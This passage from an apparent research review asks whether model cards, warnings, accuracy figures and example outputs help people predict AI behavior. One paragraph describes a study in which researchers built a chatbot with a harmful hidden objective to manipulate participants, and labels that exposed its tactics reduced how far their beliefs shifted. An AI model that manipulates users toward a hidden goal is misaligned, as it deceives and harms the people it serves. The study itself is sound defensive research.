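The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The later edition covers different companies, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, states that the researchers made the criteria for several indicators stricter. Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

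A company could score high even if users cannot predict how its model will behave. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources that went into building the model, including water use and the company's organization chart. Only a few concern the model's behavior, such as those on whether the company discloses which behaviors it prohibits or publishes the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model).

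Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions may do worse on new ones, so even a careful reader can't tell how well a published score predicts the model's performance on their own work.

### What readers make of the cards

Few researchers have observed people reading model cards. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, and showed them the card of a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand the card or know how to act on it. One complained that ethics statements often amount to "there is some bias somewhere". Another at first concluded from a correct figure that the model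 did well for one group of people, then noticed how few examples the figure was based on and changed their mind.

The researchers then built an interactive card and tried it with 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree-level training in the field. The analysts could type in their own sentences, see the model's label, dispute it, and compare accuracy across groups. Eighteen found this version easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. All 20 saw the ordinary card first and got a demonstration of the interactive one, so the order and the demonstration may explain part of the preference.

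*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system with a full report. The participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public, who used one or the other to decide whether to recommend or reject the system. Developers rated the card 67 out of 100 for usability and the report 59, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions. The researchers also assessed the quality of participants' work. This is closer to a real outcome than a usability rating, but it doesn't test whether participants could predict how the system would behave.

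No published study appears to have compared people's predictions of a model's behavior before and after they read its card. In a simple test, researchers could give the card to a randomly chosen half of the participants and ask everyone to predict the model's output in 20 cases, ten that the card covers and ten that it does not. Controlled tests of this kind exist for much shorter texts, such as one-sentence descriptions and warnings.

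### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosures. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, who use them. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A rule about informing deployers therefore does not directly help someone who plans a vacation with a chatbot.

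The most demanding of these rules concerns high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include systems that score exams, sort job applications or assess credit. According to the Commission's *Article 13* summary, providers must design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand the output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear and comprehensive instructions. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. These requirements are close to what Mitchell and colleagues proposed.

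That rule is not yet in force. In 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document a general-purpose model's capabilities and limits | Model providers inform companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025 |
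| Make clear that people are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Providers inform anyone who interacts with the system | August 2, 2026 |
| Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content | Providers enable others to detect it | August 2, 2026; for certain systems already on the market, December 2, 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition and some unreviewed texts on public matters | Deployers inform the people exposed to them | August 2, 2026 |
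| Supply instructions for high-risk systems | Providers inform deployers | December 2, 2027; for AI in regulated products, August 2, 2028 |

The transparency duty that affects most chatbot users in December 2026 is the requirement to tell them they are dealing with an AI. This notice corrects the belief that a person is answering, but users still have to guess what the AI will do. The European Commission says the transparency duties now in force aim to foster trust and integrity in the information ecosystem. Helping users predict an AI's behavior is a separate aim, which the instructions for high-risk systems would serve more directly.

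### What users say about warnings and checking

Many products carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes, which most people already know. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2 percent said it never does. People who didn't use it were about as aware of its mistakes as people who did.

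Respondents also read sample notices and highlighted the words they found helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" drew about four positive marks for each negative one, while "AI can make mistakes" drew about one and a half. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell users how to check. Some respondents wanted more than that, including one who asked, "What categories are more reliable?" Users need to know this to decide what to check.

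These ratings show what people like to read, which may include sentences that teach them nothing. Respondents also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", and Kelley and colleagues suggest that companies use such language, although no one can predict an error from it. The survey did not test whether any notice changed how often people checked for errors or which ones they found. Three of the five authors work at Google, which has an interest in how the public receives its AI products.

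In one survey, 75 percent of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they check AI output at least sometimes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites two other surveys that suggest less checking. In one, 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and in the other, fewer than a third of users checked regularly. The samples and questions differed, and "at least sometimes" is a low bar. None of these figures comes from observing people at work, so it is hard to say which is most accurate.

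How people choose what to check may matter more than how often they check. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11 percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches obvious errors but would miss a made-up court case that seemed plausible, and the user would later sincerely report that the AI had made no mistakes.

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about hallucinations, false but plausible statements by a language model. About half of those who used such models said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31 percent reported a significant loss. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One participant, who had often used ChatGPT to summarize texts, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Like the parents who turned away from the chatbot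 Dewey, this participant judged a whole system on very little evidence.

Others said their trust depended on what was at stake. One participant trusted ChatGPT completely when an error would not matter, and only 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. This is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but it doesn't predict whether the answer is right, because the AI is no more accurate when less is at stake.

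### What users learn by trying a system

Observers can see misunderstandings that users would not report. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but all were new to agents. Each spent an hour on two tasks, such as planning a vacation or making slides, and said aloud what they thought was happening and what they expected next.

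Many users did not know what to expect when they sent the agent their first instruction. Some typed only the first step of a task and planned to add the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed instructions to keep it from doing the wrong thing. One user expected to supply the source material for a set of slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. When Operator asked users to take control of its browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought it was asking them to make the slides, and one said, "You're throwing the job back at me."

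Shome and colleagues conclude that participants built their mental models from outcomes because the products gave them few clear cues beforehand. What they learned remained incomplete and specific to the task, and sometimes they learned nothing from an outcome. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and Operator often froze without an error message when a website blocked it. Participants blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. A user who blames their own computer has no reason to expect the agent to fail at the same point next time.

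Participants still rated the agents well. Average usability scores for each combination of agent and task ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, although the researchers had deliberately chosen simple tasks. An hour is too short to show whether people's expectations improve with practice, and the researchers did not score participants' forecasts. Their observations show that misunderstandings occur and what form they take, but not how common they are among experienced users.

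In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) report a field study in which people learned how a system worked after they had used it. The system sent them daily messages for four weeks to encourage physical activity. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took an active part. Five methods produced the messages. Two picked from fixed texts written by psychologists, one at random and the other with an algorithm that learned from users' ratings. In the other three, a language model adapted the message to what the user had written that day. Users rated these personalized messages at about 3.8 out of 5 and the fixed texts at about 2.7.

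At the end, nine participants ranked ten of the messages they had received, learned how the system had produced each one, and ranked the same ten again. The basic language model's messages fell from an average position of 3.5 to 4.1, while the fixed texts the learning algorithm had picked rose from 7.2 to 6.6. One participant explained that a system that learns deserved more trust than "just normal AI".

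Preferences shifted after the disclosure, but participants still ranked the language model's messages well above the fixed texts. There were only nine participants, and none ranked the messages twice without the disclosure, so some of the change may come from repeating the task. If the effect is real, anyone who writes a system card should know that describing how a system works can change how much people like its output without making them any better at predicting it.

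### Whether disclosure has to reach the user

Legal scholars doubted that disclosure works long before AI companies wrote system cards. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure rules usually fail, whether they concern mortgages, medical consent or website terms. A disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies supply it properly, and people then read it, understand it and use it well. People are less likely to read a disclosure as it gets longer, and each new notice competes for attention with all the others they receive. Yet lawmakers keep adding requirements, because disclosure costs the government little and few people oppose it.

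Much of the evidence on AI fits this account. Model cards often lack a limitations section, specialists doubt that lay readers can use the cards, and the warning users see most often states what most of them already believe. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is weakest for short statements that appear when someone needs them. For example, a note beside an image generator saying that it cannot produce legible text takes very little effort to read.

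Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, reach a more mixed verdict. They agree that limited attention and poor judgment of probabilities can weaken a disclosure or even reverse its intended effect, but they also review evidence that simple, standardized and vivid formats work better. They add that even when disclosure has little effect on the public, it often changes the behavior of the companies that must disclose, which may, for example, fix a fault to avoid reporting it.

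Defenders of model cards can therefore argue that a card is useful even if no ordinary user reads it, as long as auditors, journalists, regulators and corporate buyers do. Wan and colleagues see their Index this way, and name policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors among those it supports. There is some evidence that the Index affects companies. When the researchers asked for transparency reports in 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The effect doesn't seem to last without continued pressure, since Wan and colleagues list changes from 2024 to 2025 for six companies, and all six lost points.

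Intermediaries such as hospitals and reviewers can help users make better decisions without making them better at predicting what a system will do. A hospital that rejects an unreliable system after reading its model card protects its doctors from that system's errors, including doctors who would have trusted it. But a traveler who picks a well-reviewed AI booking agent still has to guess how it will interpret "cheapest". Reviewers also need enough detail to test a company's claims themselves, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish too little about their evaluations for outsiders to repeat them.

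## Experiments that describe the system's behavior in advance

In controlled experiments, researchers have tested messages much shorter than a model card. Some only compare the AI to a kind of person, while others state how often it fails on a particular kind of photograph. More specific messages could in principle help people more in predicting errors, but most of the experiments measured trust, satisfaction or reliance instead of how well people predicted errors.

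### Metaphors and beliefs about motives

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), 140 people planned a vacation by chatting with a travel bot. Beforehand, some read a line comparing the bot to a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", others read one comparing it to a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and a control group read no comparison. Customer-support workers actually typed the bot's answers without knowing what each participant had read, so every group got much the same help.

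People who had read a description of the bot as a toddler or teenager expected it to be harder to use. They rated its expected ease of use at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the two professional metaphors and 2.99 for no metaphor. After the chat, the order reversed, with ratings of 4.02 for the toddler and teenager and 3.58 for the professionals. People were also more willing to keep using the bot after the toddler and teenager metaphors, at 4.25 compared with 3.42. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations.

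A trained person was playing the bot, so it was as capable as one. The toddler metaphor therefore gave people the less accurate expectation but left them more satisfied. In another of the experiments, people were more eager to try a bot whose metaphor suggested competence and warmth. Companies may therefore have little reason to describe their AI accurately, since overstating what it can do may attract sign-ups and understating it may help keep users.

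Beliefs about an AI's motives can have similar effects. ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, an interview with Pat Pataranutaporn and Ed Finn, describes an experiment in which they and two colleagues gave people a short statement about an AI's inner motives before they talked to it. People who imagined that the AI cared about them tended to find it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with a more sophisticated AI. People's beliefs also affected how they talked to the AI, and its replies then reinforced those beliefs. A user who expects warmth may therefore get more of it, but will be no better at predicting the AI's mistakes.

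### Warnings attached to every answer

A notice that an AI can make mistakes is true, but it applies equally to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a controlled test in which people got advice from a language model on law school admission questions and numerical estimates. For one group, the researchers ended each piece of advice with a sentence that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

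Since the sentence followed good and bad advice alike, it gave participants no reason to doubt one answer more than another. A notice like this can make people more cautious in general, which should reduce over-reliance but may increase under-reliance. It can also prompt them to check the answers and so find out which are wrong. The researchers expected a fixed notice to work best on new or occasional users, and doubted that its effect would last. They mention showing it only when error rates are particularly high as an alternative. Users could then take its appearance as a sign that the system is more likely to be wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the same concern about repetition, since one standardized disclaimer often accompanies many types of answers.

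Tests of warnings usually measure how people use the AI's advice. For example, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, with or without the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning. The researchers measured how students responded to its diagnostic advice, not how well they predicted its errors.

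### A stated accuracy figure

A stated accuracy percentage is more informative than a warning, and people act on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of the time on earlier data, and others had read no figure. After 20 dates, all participants learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

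Everyone saw the same predictions from the model, but people who had read that it was 90 or 95 percent accurate followed them more often than people who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained about 6 percent of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, but only 1.4 percent once they had seen the model's score. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

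All the stated figures were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models that achieved those accuracies on a separate set of 500 speed daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. A figure that is true for one set of cases can be wrong for the cases a user sees. Participants who read "60 percent" had good reason to be wary of the model, even though it then got 80 percent right.

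After feedback, the effect of the stated accuracy depended on what people had seen. In a second experiment, with 757 people, Yin and colleagues told some participants that the model had been right on only 55 percent of the first 20 dates. Whether these participants had originally read 60 or 90 percent then did not detectably affect their reliance on the model. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50 and 90 percent, and this wider gap still affected reliance after the same poor score.

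In the first experiment, participants agreed with the model more often after feedback, even those who had read that its accuracy was 90 or 95 percent and then saw it score 80 percent. This is hard to explain if people simply compared the model's score with its advertised accuracy. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as it had. They suggest having people try a task alone before they use a model for it. This would help users judge whether the model is better than they are on average, but not which of its predictions to reject.

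*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy affected users' reliance on it more than the confidence score shown with each prediction.

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) asked people how accurate they expected an AI system to be, which Yin and colleagues had not done. The system was an email assistant that highlights meeting requests. The researchers made it right only half the time because people in a pretest had expected about 75 percent accuracy. After a short demonstration, some participants saw a gauge that gave the accuracy as 50 percent. These participants then rated how well the assistant worked at about 68 percent on average, compared with 79 percent for those who had not seen the gauge. The gauge brought ratings closer to the true accuracy, but they were still about 18 points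 too high.

In a second experiment, participants used the assistant to handle 20 emails. It came in two versions, and each was right on ten emails. The first missed eight meeting requests and wrongly highlighted two other emails, and the second missed two requests and wrongly highlighted eight. Participants rated the first version's accuracy at about 58 percent and the second's at 71 percent. Kocielnik and colleagues think the ratings differed because users can easily ignore a wrong highlight, but after a missed request they have to read more carefully and schedule the meeting by hand.

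Some participants first saw the gauge, a table of examples or a slider for adjusting how readily the assistant highlights emails. For the version that missed more requests, these preparations together raised acceptance from 4.56 to 5.23 out of 7. They did not detectably change acceptance of the other version, and they did not make people faster or more accurate at the task.

### What an average leaves out

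The gauge showed 50 percent for both versions of the email assistant, although users needed to look for missed requests with one and ignore some of the highlights with the other. Similarly, an overall figure doesn't show users when errors are concentrated in one kind of case.

Suppose an AI is right on 90 percent of 1,000 cases, but on only 50 percent of a subgroup of 100 of those cases. Without the AI's help, its user would be right 80 percent of the time on every kind of case.

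| Cases | Number | AI right | User right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak subgroup | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| All others | 900 | 850 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

A user who knows only the 90 percent figure does best by accepting every answer, and gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right. A user who also knows about the subgroup can decide those 100 cases without the AI and get 930 right. A more precise overall figure would not help the first user get the extra 30, because it would still give the same forecast for every case.

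The gain also depends on how well the user does without the AI, because even a perfect description of the AI's weakness doesn't give the user the skill to make up for it. A user who would get half of the subgroup right alone gains nothing by taking it over, and one who would get 40 percent right loses ten correct answers.

### Descriptions of particular weaknesses

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the effect of "behavior descriptions", which are statements of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases, with 225 people. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, labeled satellite images, or identified birds. For each task, one group worked without AI, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw AI answers with behavior descriptions.

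Each participant judged 30 items. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one weak subgroup and one of five in another. Participants read that it was 90 percent accurate, although it was right on 73 percent of the 30 items. The third group of participants also saw a description with each of the ten items from the weak subgroups, such as a statement that the model was 20 percent accurate for this type of item.

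| Task | Weak subgroups | Overall accuracy with descriptions, compared with no AI | Accuracy on weak subgroups, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher (95% interval: 6 to 22 points) | No detectable difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
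| Birds | Cactus and house wrens; red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers | Higher (95% interval: 0 to 16 points) | Higher for woodpeckers only |

For reviews and birds, people who saw the AI's answers and the descriptions did better than people who worked alone, while people who saw only the answers did not do significantly better. But the descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task compared with showing the AI's answers alone, which is the comparison that isolates their effect. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

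The results for two woodpecker species in the birds task are the clearest evidence that descriptions help people catch an AI's failures. People could tell the two species apart fairly well by themselves, but they did worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were often wrong. Those who also read that the AI confused the species did better than those who saw only its answers. Across the whole task, people given descriptions were more accurate on average than either the AI or people working alone.

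Cabrera and colleagues also propose that descriptions make people rely on the AI more where it performs well. If an AI's errors seem confined to a few recognizable groups, the rest of its answers look more dependable. On the 20 ordinary items, participants with descriptions followed the AI more in every task than those who saw only its answers. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker, however, because both groups with AI did better on these items than people without it, and Cabrera and colleagues report no significant difference between the two.

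Descriptions did not help with satellite images because participants labeled about 90 percent of them correctly without AI. They could therefore spot most of the AI's errors themselves and had little to gain from its advice.

With the reviews, by contrast, participants seem to have lacked the skill to act on the warnings. They were right only about 56 percent of the time without AI, and a warning that the AI was probably wrong about a short review did not make them better judges of short reviews. But because a review is either genuine or fake, they could have reversed the AI's answer whenever a description gave its accuracy as below 50 percent and accepted it otherwise. They would then have got 26 of the 30 right, compared with 22 for the AI. Their accuracy did not detectably improve on the subgroups where the AI was weak, so few can have followed this rule consistently. A more explicit message,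 such as "choose the other answer", might have worked better. Cabrera and colleagues recommend telling users both when and how to override an AI.

The descriptions had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they wanted to use it again. A company that surveyed only attitudes would have wrongly concluded that the descriptions had no effect, even in the woodpecker case.

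This experiment leaves open how much people learned about the AI. The interface showed each description next to the items it applied to, so nobody had to remember a weakness or recognize a case of it. No group saw only a prompt to look carefully at the same ten items, so some of the benefit may have come from extra attention. People who saw descriptions did become more accurate over the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per review and 0.3 per bird. Researchers could test whether these people had learned where the AI fails by removing the descriptions halfway through and checking whether they still caught its errors.

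### A display of the model's internal signals

People who write their own instructions for a chatbot need to predict what personality those instructions will produce. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. After writing the instructions, participants rated how strongly they expected the chatbot to show traits such as empathy, honesty and formality. Some then saw a circular chart of the traits the researchers' method predicted, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then chatted with their chatbot for up to ten minutes and could revise the instructions.

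The predictions came from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To find the signal for empathy, for example, Karny and colleagues had the model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate and under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction, b, associated with empathy. They then measured how far the activations at the end of a participant's instructions, a, pointed that way:

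trait score = (a · b) / |b|

Participants' forecasts differed significantly from these scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analyzed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Still, when participants forecast more of a trait, their chatbots generally did score higher on it.

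Some of this apparent optimism may come from the scale. Karny and colleagues set the top of each trait's scale using instructions written to express that trait as strongly as possible, but participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 without seeing those extremes. The scores are also only predictions of the chatbot's behavior. When the researchers generated instructions with five different levels of each trait, the scores tracked the intended level well for empathy and toxicity but poorly for hallucination. A participant's forecast about hallucination could therefore disagree with the score and still be right about what the chatbot will do.

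People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. Those who saw it reported more trust in their chatbot at the end (5.60 compared with 5.13), but this result is uncertain because the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. They revised their instructions about as often as the others and ended up with similar chatbots.

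Participants forecast the traits only before they saw the chart, so whether it improved their predictions is unknown. Karny and colleagues could have tested this by having everyone write instructions for another chatbot and forecast its traits before seeing any scores. One participant's comment suggests that the chart can be useful. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that these were not a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot.

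Specific information can have a large effect when it appears during a conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages and explained what it might be trying to achieve. These participants' beliefs moved 78 percent less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no disclosures. In earlier interviews, participants had rarely used a detailed side panel but did notice short labels under the messages, so Smith and colleagues kept the labels and dropped the panel. The experiment did not test a general warning, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from naming the tactics.

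### Whether makers know what to describe

Smith and colleagues knew what to disclose because they had designed the chatbot to manipulate people. Cabrera and colleagues likewise chose their AI's weaknesses, so their descriptions covered all the main ones. A real developer must first discover a failure, and might then be expected to fix it instead of warning users.

Cabrera and colleagues reply that known failures are often hard to fix. Developers can't edit a neural network the way they edit ordinary code, and practitioners report that fixing one problem can cause the model to fail elsewhere. The necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find, as with recordings of uncommon accents. Descriptions can help users in the meantime, and developers can revise them when a model changes. Cabrera and colleagues add that quality testers and users could also report failures, so developers wouldn't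 have to find them all.

This explains why a developer might describe a failure instead of fixing it, but developers can't describe failures nobody has found. Those failures could do more harm if descriptions make people rely more on the AI everywhere else. In the earlier example, suppose there are another 100 cases where the AI is right only 60 percent of the time and nobody knows it. A user who hands over half of them and decides the rest alone, with 80 percent accuracy, gets 70 right on average. If a description of the first subgroup persuades the user to hand over 90 of these 100 cases, the average falls to 62. No one has shown that this happens, but it follows from the second mechanism that Cabrera and colleagues propose. A developer could reduce the risk by stating which kinds of cases it has tested, so that users don't take the absence of a warning as evidence of reliability.

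The objection is weaker when an AI makes choices that have no right answer. A developer can report that a model gives away about half of 100 tokens without first discovering a failure. It only has to run the model repeatedly and publish the result, much as He and colleagues did with GPT-4o. None of the experiments above gave people such a description, so it is unknown whether one would reduce anthropomorphic projection or self-projection.

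## Experiments that teach from example outputs

Developers who can't describe how a system behaves can still show people examples of its output. Popowski and colleagues tested how much people learn from such examples, with 1,250 participants in the United States. Each participant saw a feed of political social media posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms and was told nothing about how the algorithm worked. The feed mixed posts from the top eighth of the ranking with posts from the bottom eighth. Participants studied it for at least a minute and then practiced on ten pairs of posts, guessing which post the algorithm had ranked higher and learning each time whether they were right. Finally, they judged 30 new pairs without feedback.

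Participants averaged 85 percent accuracy on five of the algorithms and 54 percent on the other 20, where guessing would give 50 percent. The complexity of the software did not explain the difference. People could predict a neural network that ranks posts by toxicity, but not a simple program that counts commas.

Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions.

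| Condition | What it requires | A feed that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the ranking comes easily to mind | Ranks posts by commas as a share of all punctuation |
| Compact | People can think of the idea as a single concept | Takes likes minus twenty times retweets, then divides by views |
| Aligned | The algorithm applies the idea as people would | Ranks posts by likes, but swaps some of them at random |

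"Aligned" here means that a person and an algorithm apply a concept in the same way, for example by labeling the same posts as toxic. It does not mean that the algorithm shares human values.

### Whether the three conditions are necessary and sufficient

The results fit the claim well. Participants scored at least 79.6 percent on every algorithm that met all three conditions, and at most 61.6 percent on any that did not. Meeting only one or two conditions made no detectable difference.

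The evidence that the conditions are sufficient is weaker than it looks. All five algorithms that met them had also been in an earlier version of the study, so the researchers already had reason to expect that people would predict them well. The researchers also judged for themselves whether each algorithm met each condition, and answered yes or no even though they accept that the conditions are matters of degree. Finally, alignment nearly guarantees the result, because people who have found the right concept and apply it as the algorithm does are almost certain to predict correctly.

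The test of whether all three conditions are necessary was harder, because 16 of the 20 algorithms that failed at least one condition were new. But the earlier study had produced an exception, a feed ranked by likes divided by views. People predicted it clearly better than chance, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. Many participants had used other rules that happened to give similar rankings, and accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts for which those rules did not work. The researchers then dropped this feed from the final study, partly because they were no longer sure how to classify it. Their explanation is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if the researchers who proposed it can reconsider which cases it covers.

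In the final study, 8 percent of participants scored 80 percent or more on the prediction task with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One participant got 87 percent on the formula that used likes, retweets and views by usually putting the shorter post on top. This would stop working on a feed where short posts did badly, so a high score on one set of examples doesn't guarantee good predictions on another.

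Most participants who failed had not found the rule. Those whose description fully matched the algorithm were right 97.5 percent of the time. For algorithms that met all three conditions, 61 percent of participants described the rule correctly or nearly so, compared with less than 1 percent for the other algorithms. When an algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44 percent of participants still believed it used them. A sentence stating the rule might therefore help more than extra examples when the rule is unfamiliar, but no group in the experiment received such a sentence.

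These conditions suggest that examples could help people predict the choices an AI makes for them in similar cases, but could mislead them in different ones. Someone who saw GPT-4o divide 100 tokens and then 300 could probably work out its usual split, but would then misjudge what it does in the dictator game where the recipient gets double. Popowski and colleagues tested only feeds of political posts, and only pairs of posts that the algorithm had ranked far apart, so closer decisions may be harder to predict.

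### Choosing examples that a user will remember

A random sample of outputs may be mostly cases that users would have handled correctly anyway. In machine teaching, researchers use a mathematical model of the learner to choose examples that will change what the learner does. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) applied this method to people who must decide, case by case, whether to let an AI answer for them.

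They assume that users start with a prior rule, such as letting the AI answer whenever they are unsure. Each teaching example adds a memory with three parts: the case, the lesson (use the AI or don't), and a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for users to apply the lesson. If several lessons apply, users give more weight to those from more similar cases. If none applies, they fall back on the prior rule.

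The algorithm chooses teaching examples in four steps:

1. For each case in a large set, it works out whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right. This gives the correct lesson for that case.
2. It calculates how many errors the user and the AI would make together if the user followed only the prior rule.
3. It tries adding each case as an example, with each possible radius, and keeps the combination that removes the most errors. It can also require that most or all of the cases within the radius share the same lesson.
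4. It repeats the third step until it has enough examples.

This method is "greedy" because it picks the best next example without planning ahead. If all the cases within each radius share a lesson, the method removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the errors that the best possible set of examples would remove. For instance, if an untaught user would make 100 errors and the best nine examples would reduce these to 40, nine examples chosen greedily would leave at most 62.

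The guarantee applies to a user who learns exactly as the model assumes. In a simulation where such a user labeled pictures with an AI's help, four chosen examples raised accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 percent. Eight random examples raised it to 95.3 percent, so selection added little here. The method also requires information about where the user makes mistakes. In another simulation, the taught user was about 6 points below the best possible accuracy when the algorithm had this information and 13 points below when it did not.

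The researchers then taught real people. Participants first answered a question or let the AI answer it, then saw both the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two related cases that called for opposite decisions, along with words typical of that kind of question. Finally, they wrote down a rule in their own words, which they could consult during the test.

The 150 participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. One group studied nine examples chosen by the greedy method, another studied examples chosen with LIME, an older method, and a third received no teaching. Answers earned up to 100 points for how closely their words matched the correct answer. The group with greedy examples averaged 58.2 points and the untaught group 57.6, so teaching made almost no difference overall.

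This comparison gave the untaught group an advantage, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Participants who had studied the greedy examples did better than the untaught group on questions they answered themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6) but worse on questions they left to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8).

Half of the 50 people who studied the greedy examples wrote accurate rules about which topics the AI was good or bad at, compared with 14 of 50 with the older method. In the greedy group, people who wrote accurate rules averaged 62.8 points and the rest averaged 53.5. The rules may not have caused the difference, since the people who wrote them may have been more careful workers. Even people with accurate rules often did not follow them. If they had left the AI only questions on its good topics, they would have averaged close to 100 points on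 those questions, but they averaged 53.4 on the questions they left to it.

### Examples for users who expect the AI to agree with them

Bayesian teaching chooses examples for what they will lead a learner to believe. As *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out, it needs a fact about the AI to convey, a set of possible examples, a model of the learner, and a rule for choosing among the examples. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used this rule for an AI that labels pictures:

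P(teacher shows these examples) ∝ P(learner predicts the AI's actual label, given the picture and these examples)

Suppose the AI labels a picture of a barn with a weathervane as "flagpole". Most people would expect it to answer "barn". The teacher therefore looks for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead a simulated learner to predict "flagpole".

In the main experiment, 631 people predicted which of two labels the AI had given to each of about 150 pictures, without feedback. Yang and colleagues chose the pictures so that the AI was wrong on two-thirds of them. Without help, people predicted 85 percent of the AI's correct answers but only 33 percent of its errors. They mostly assumed that the AI would see what they saw, which resembles the self-projection that He and colleagues found in gambles and gifts. People were also worse at predicting errors on familiar kinds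 of objects, where they were surer of the right answer.

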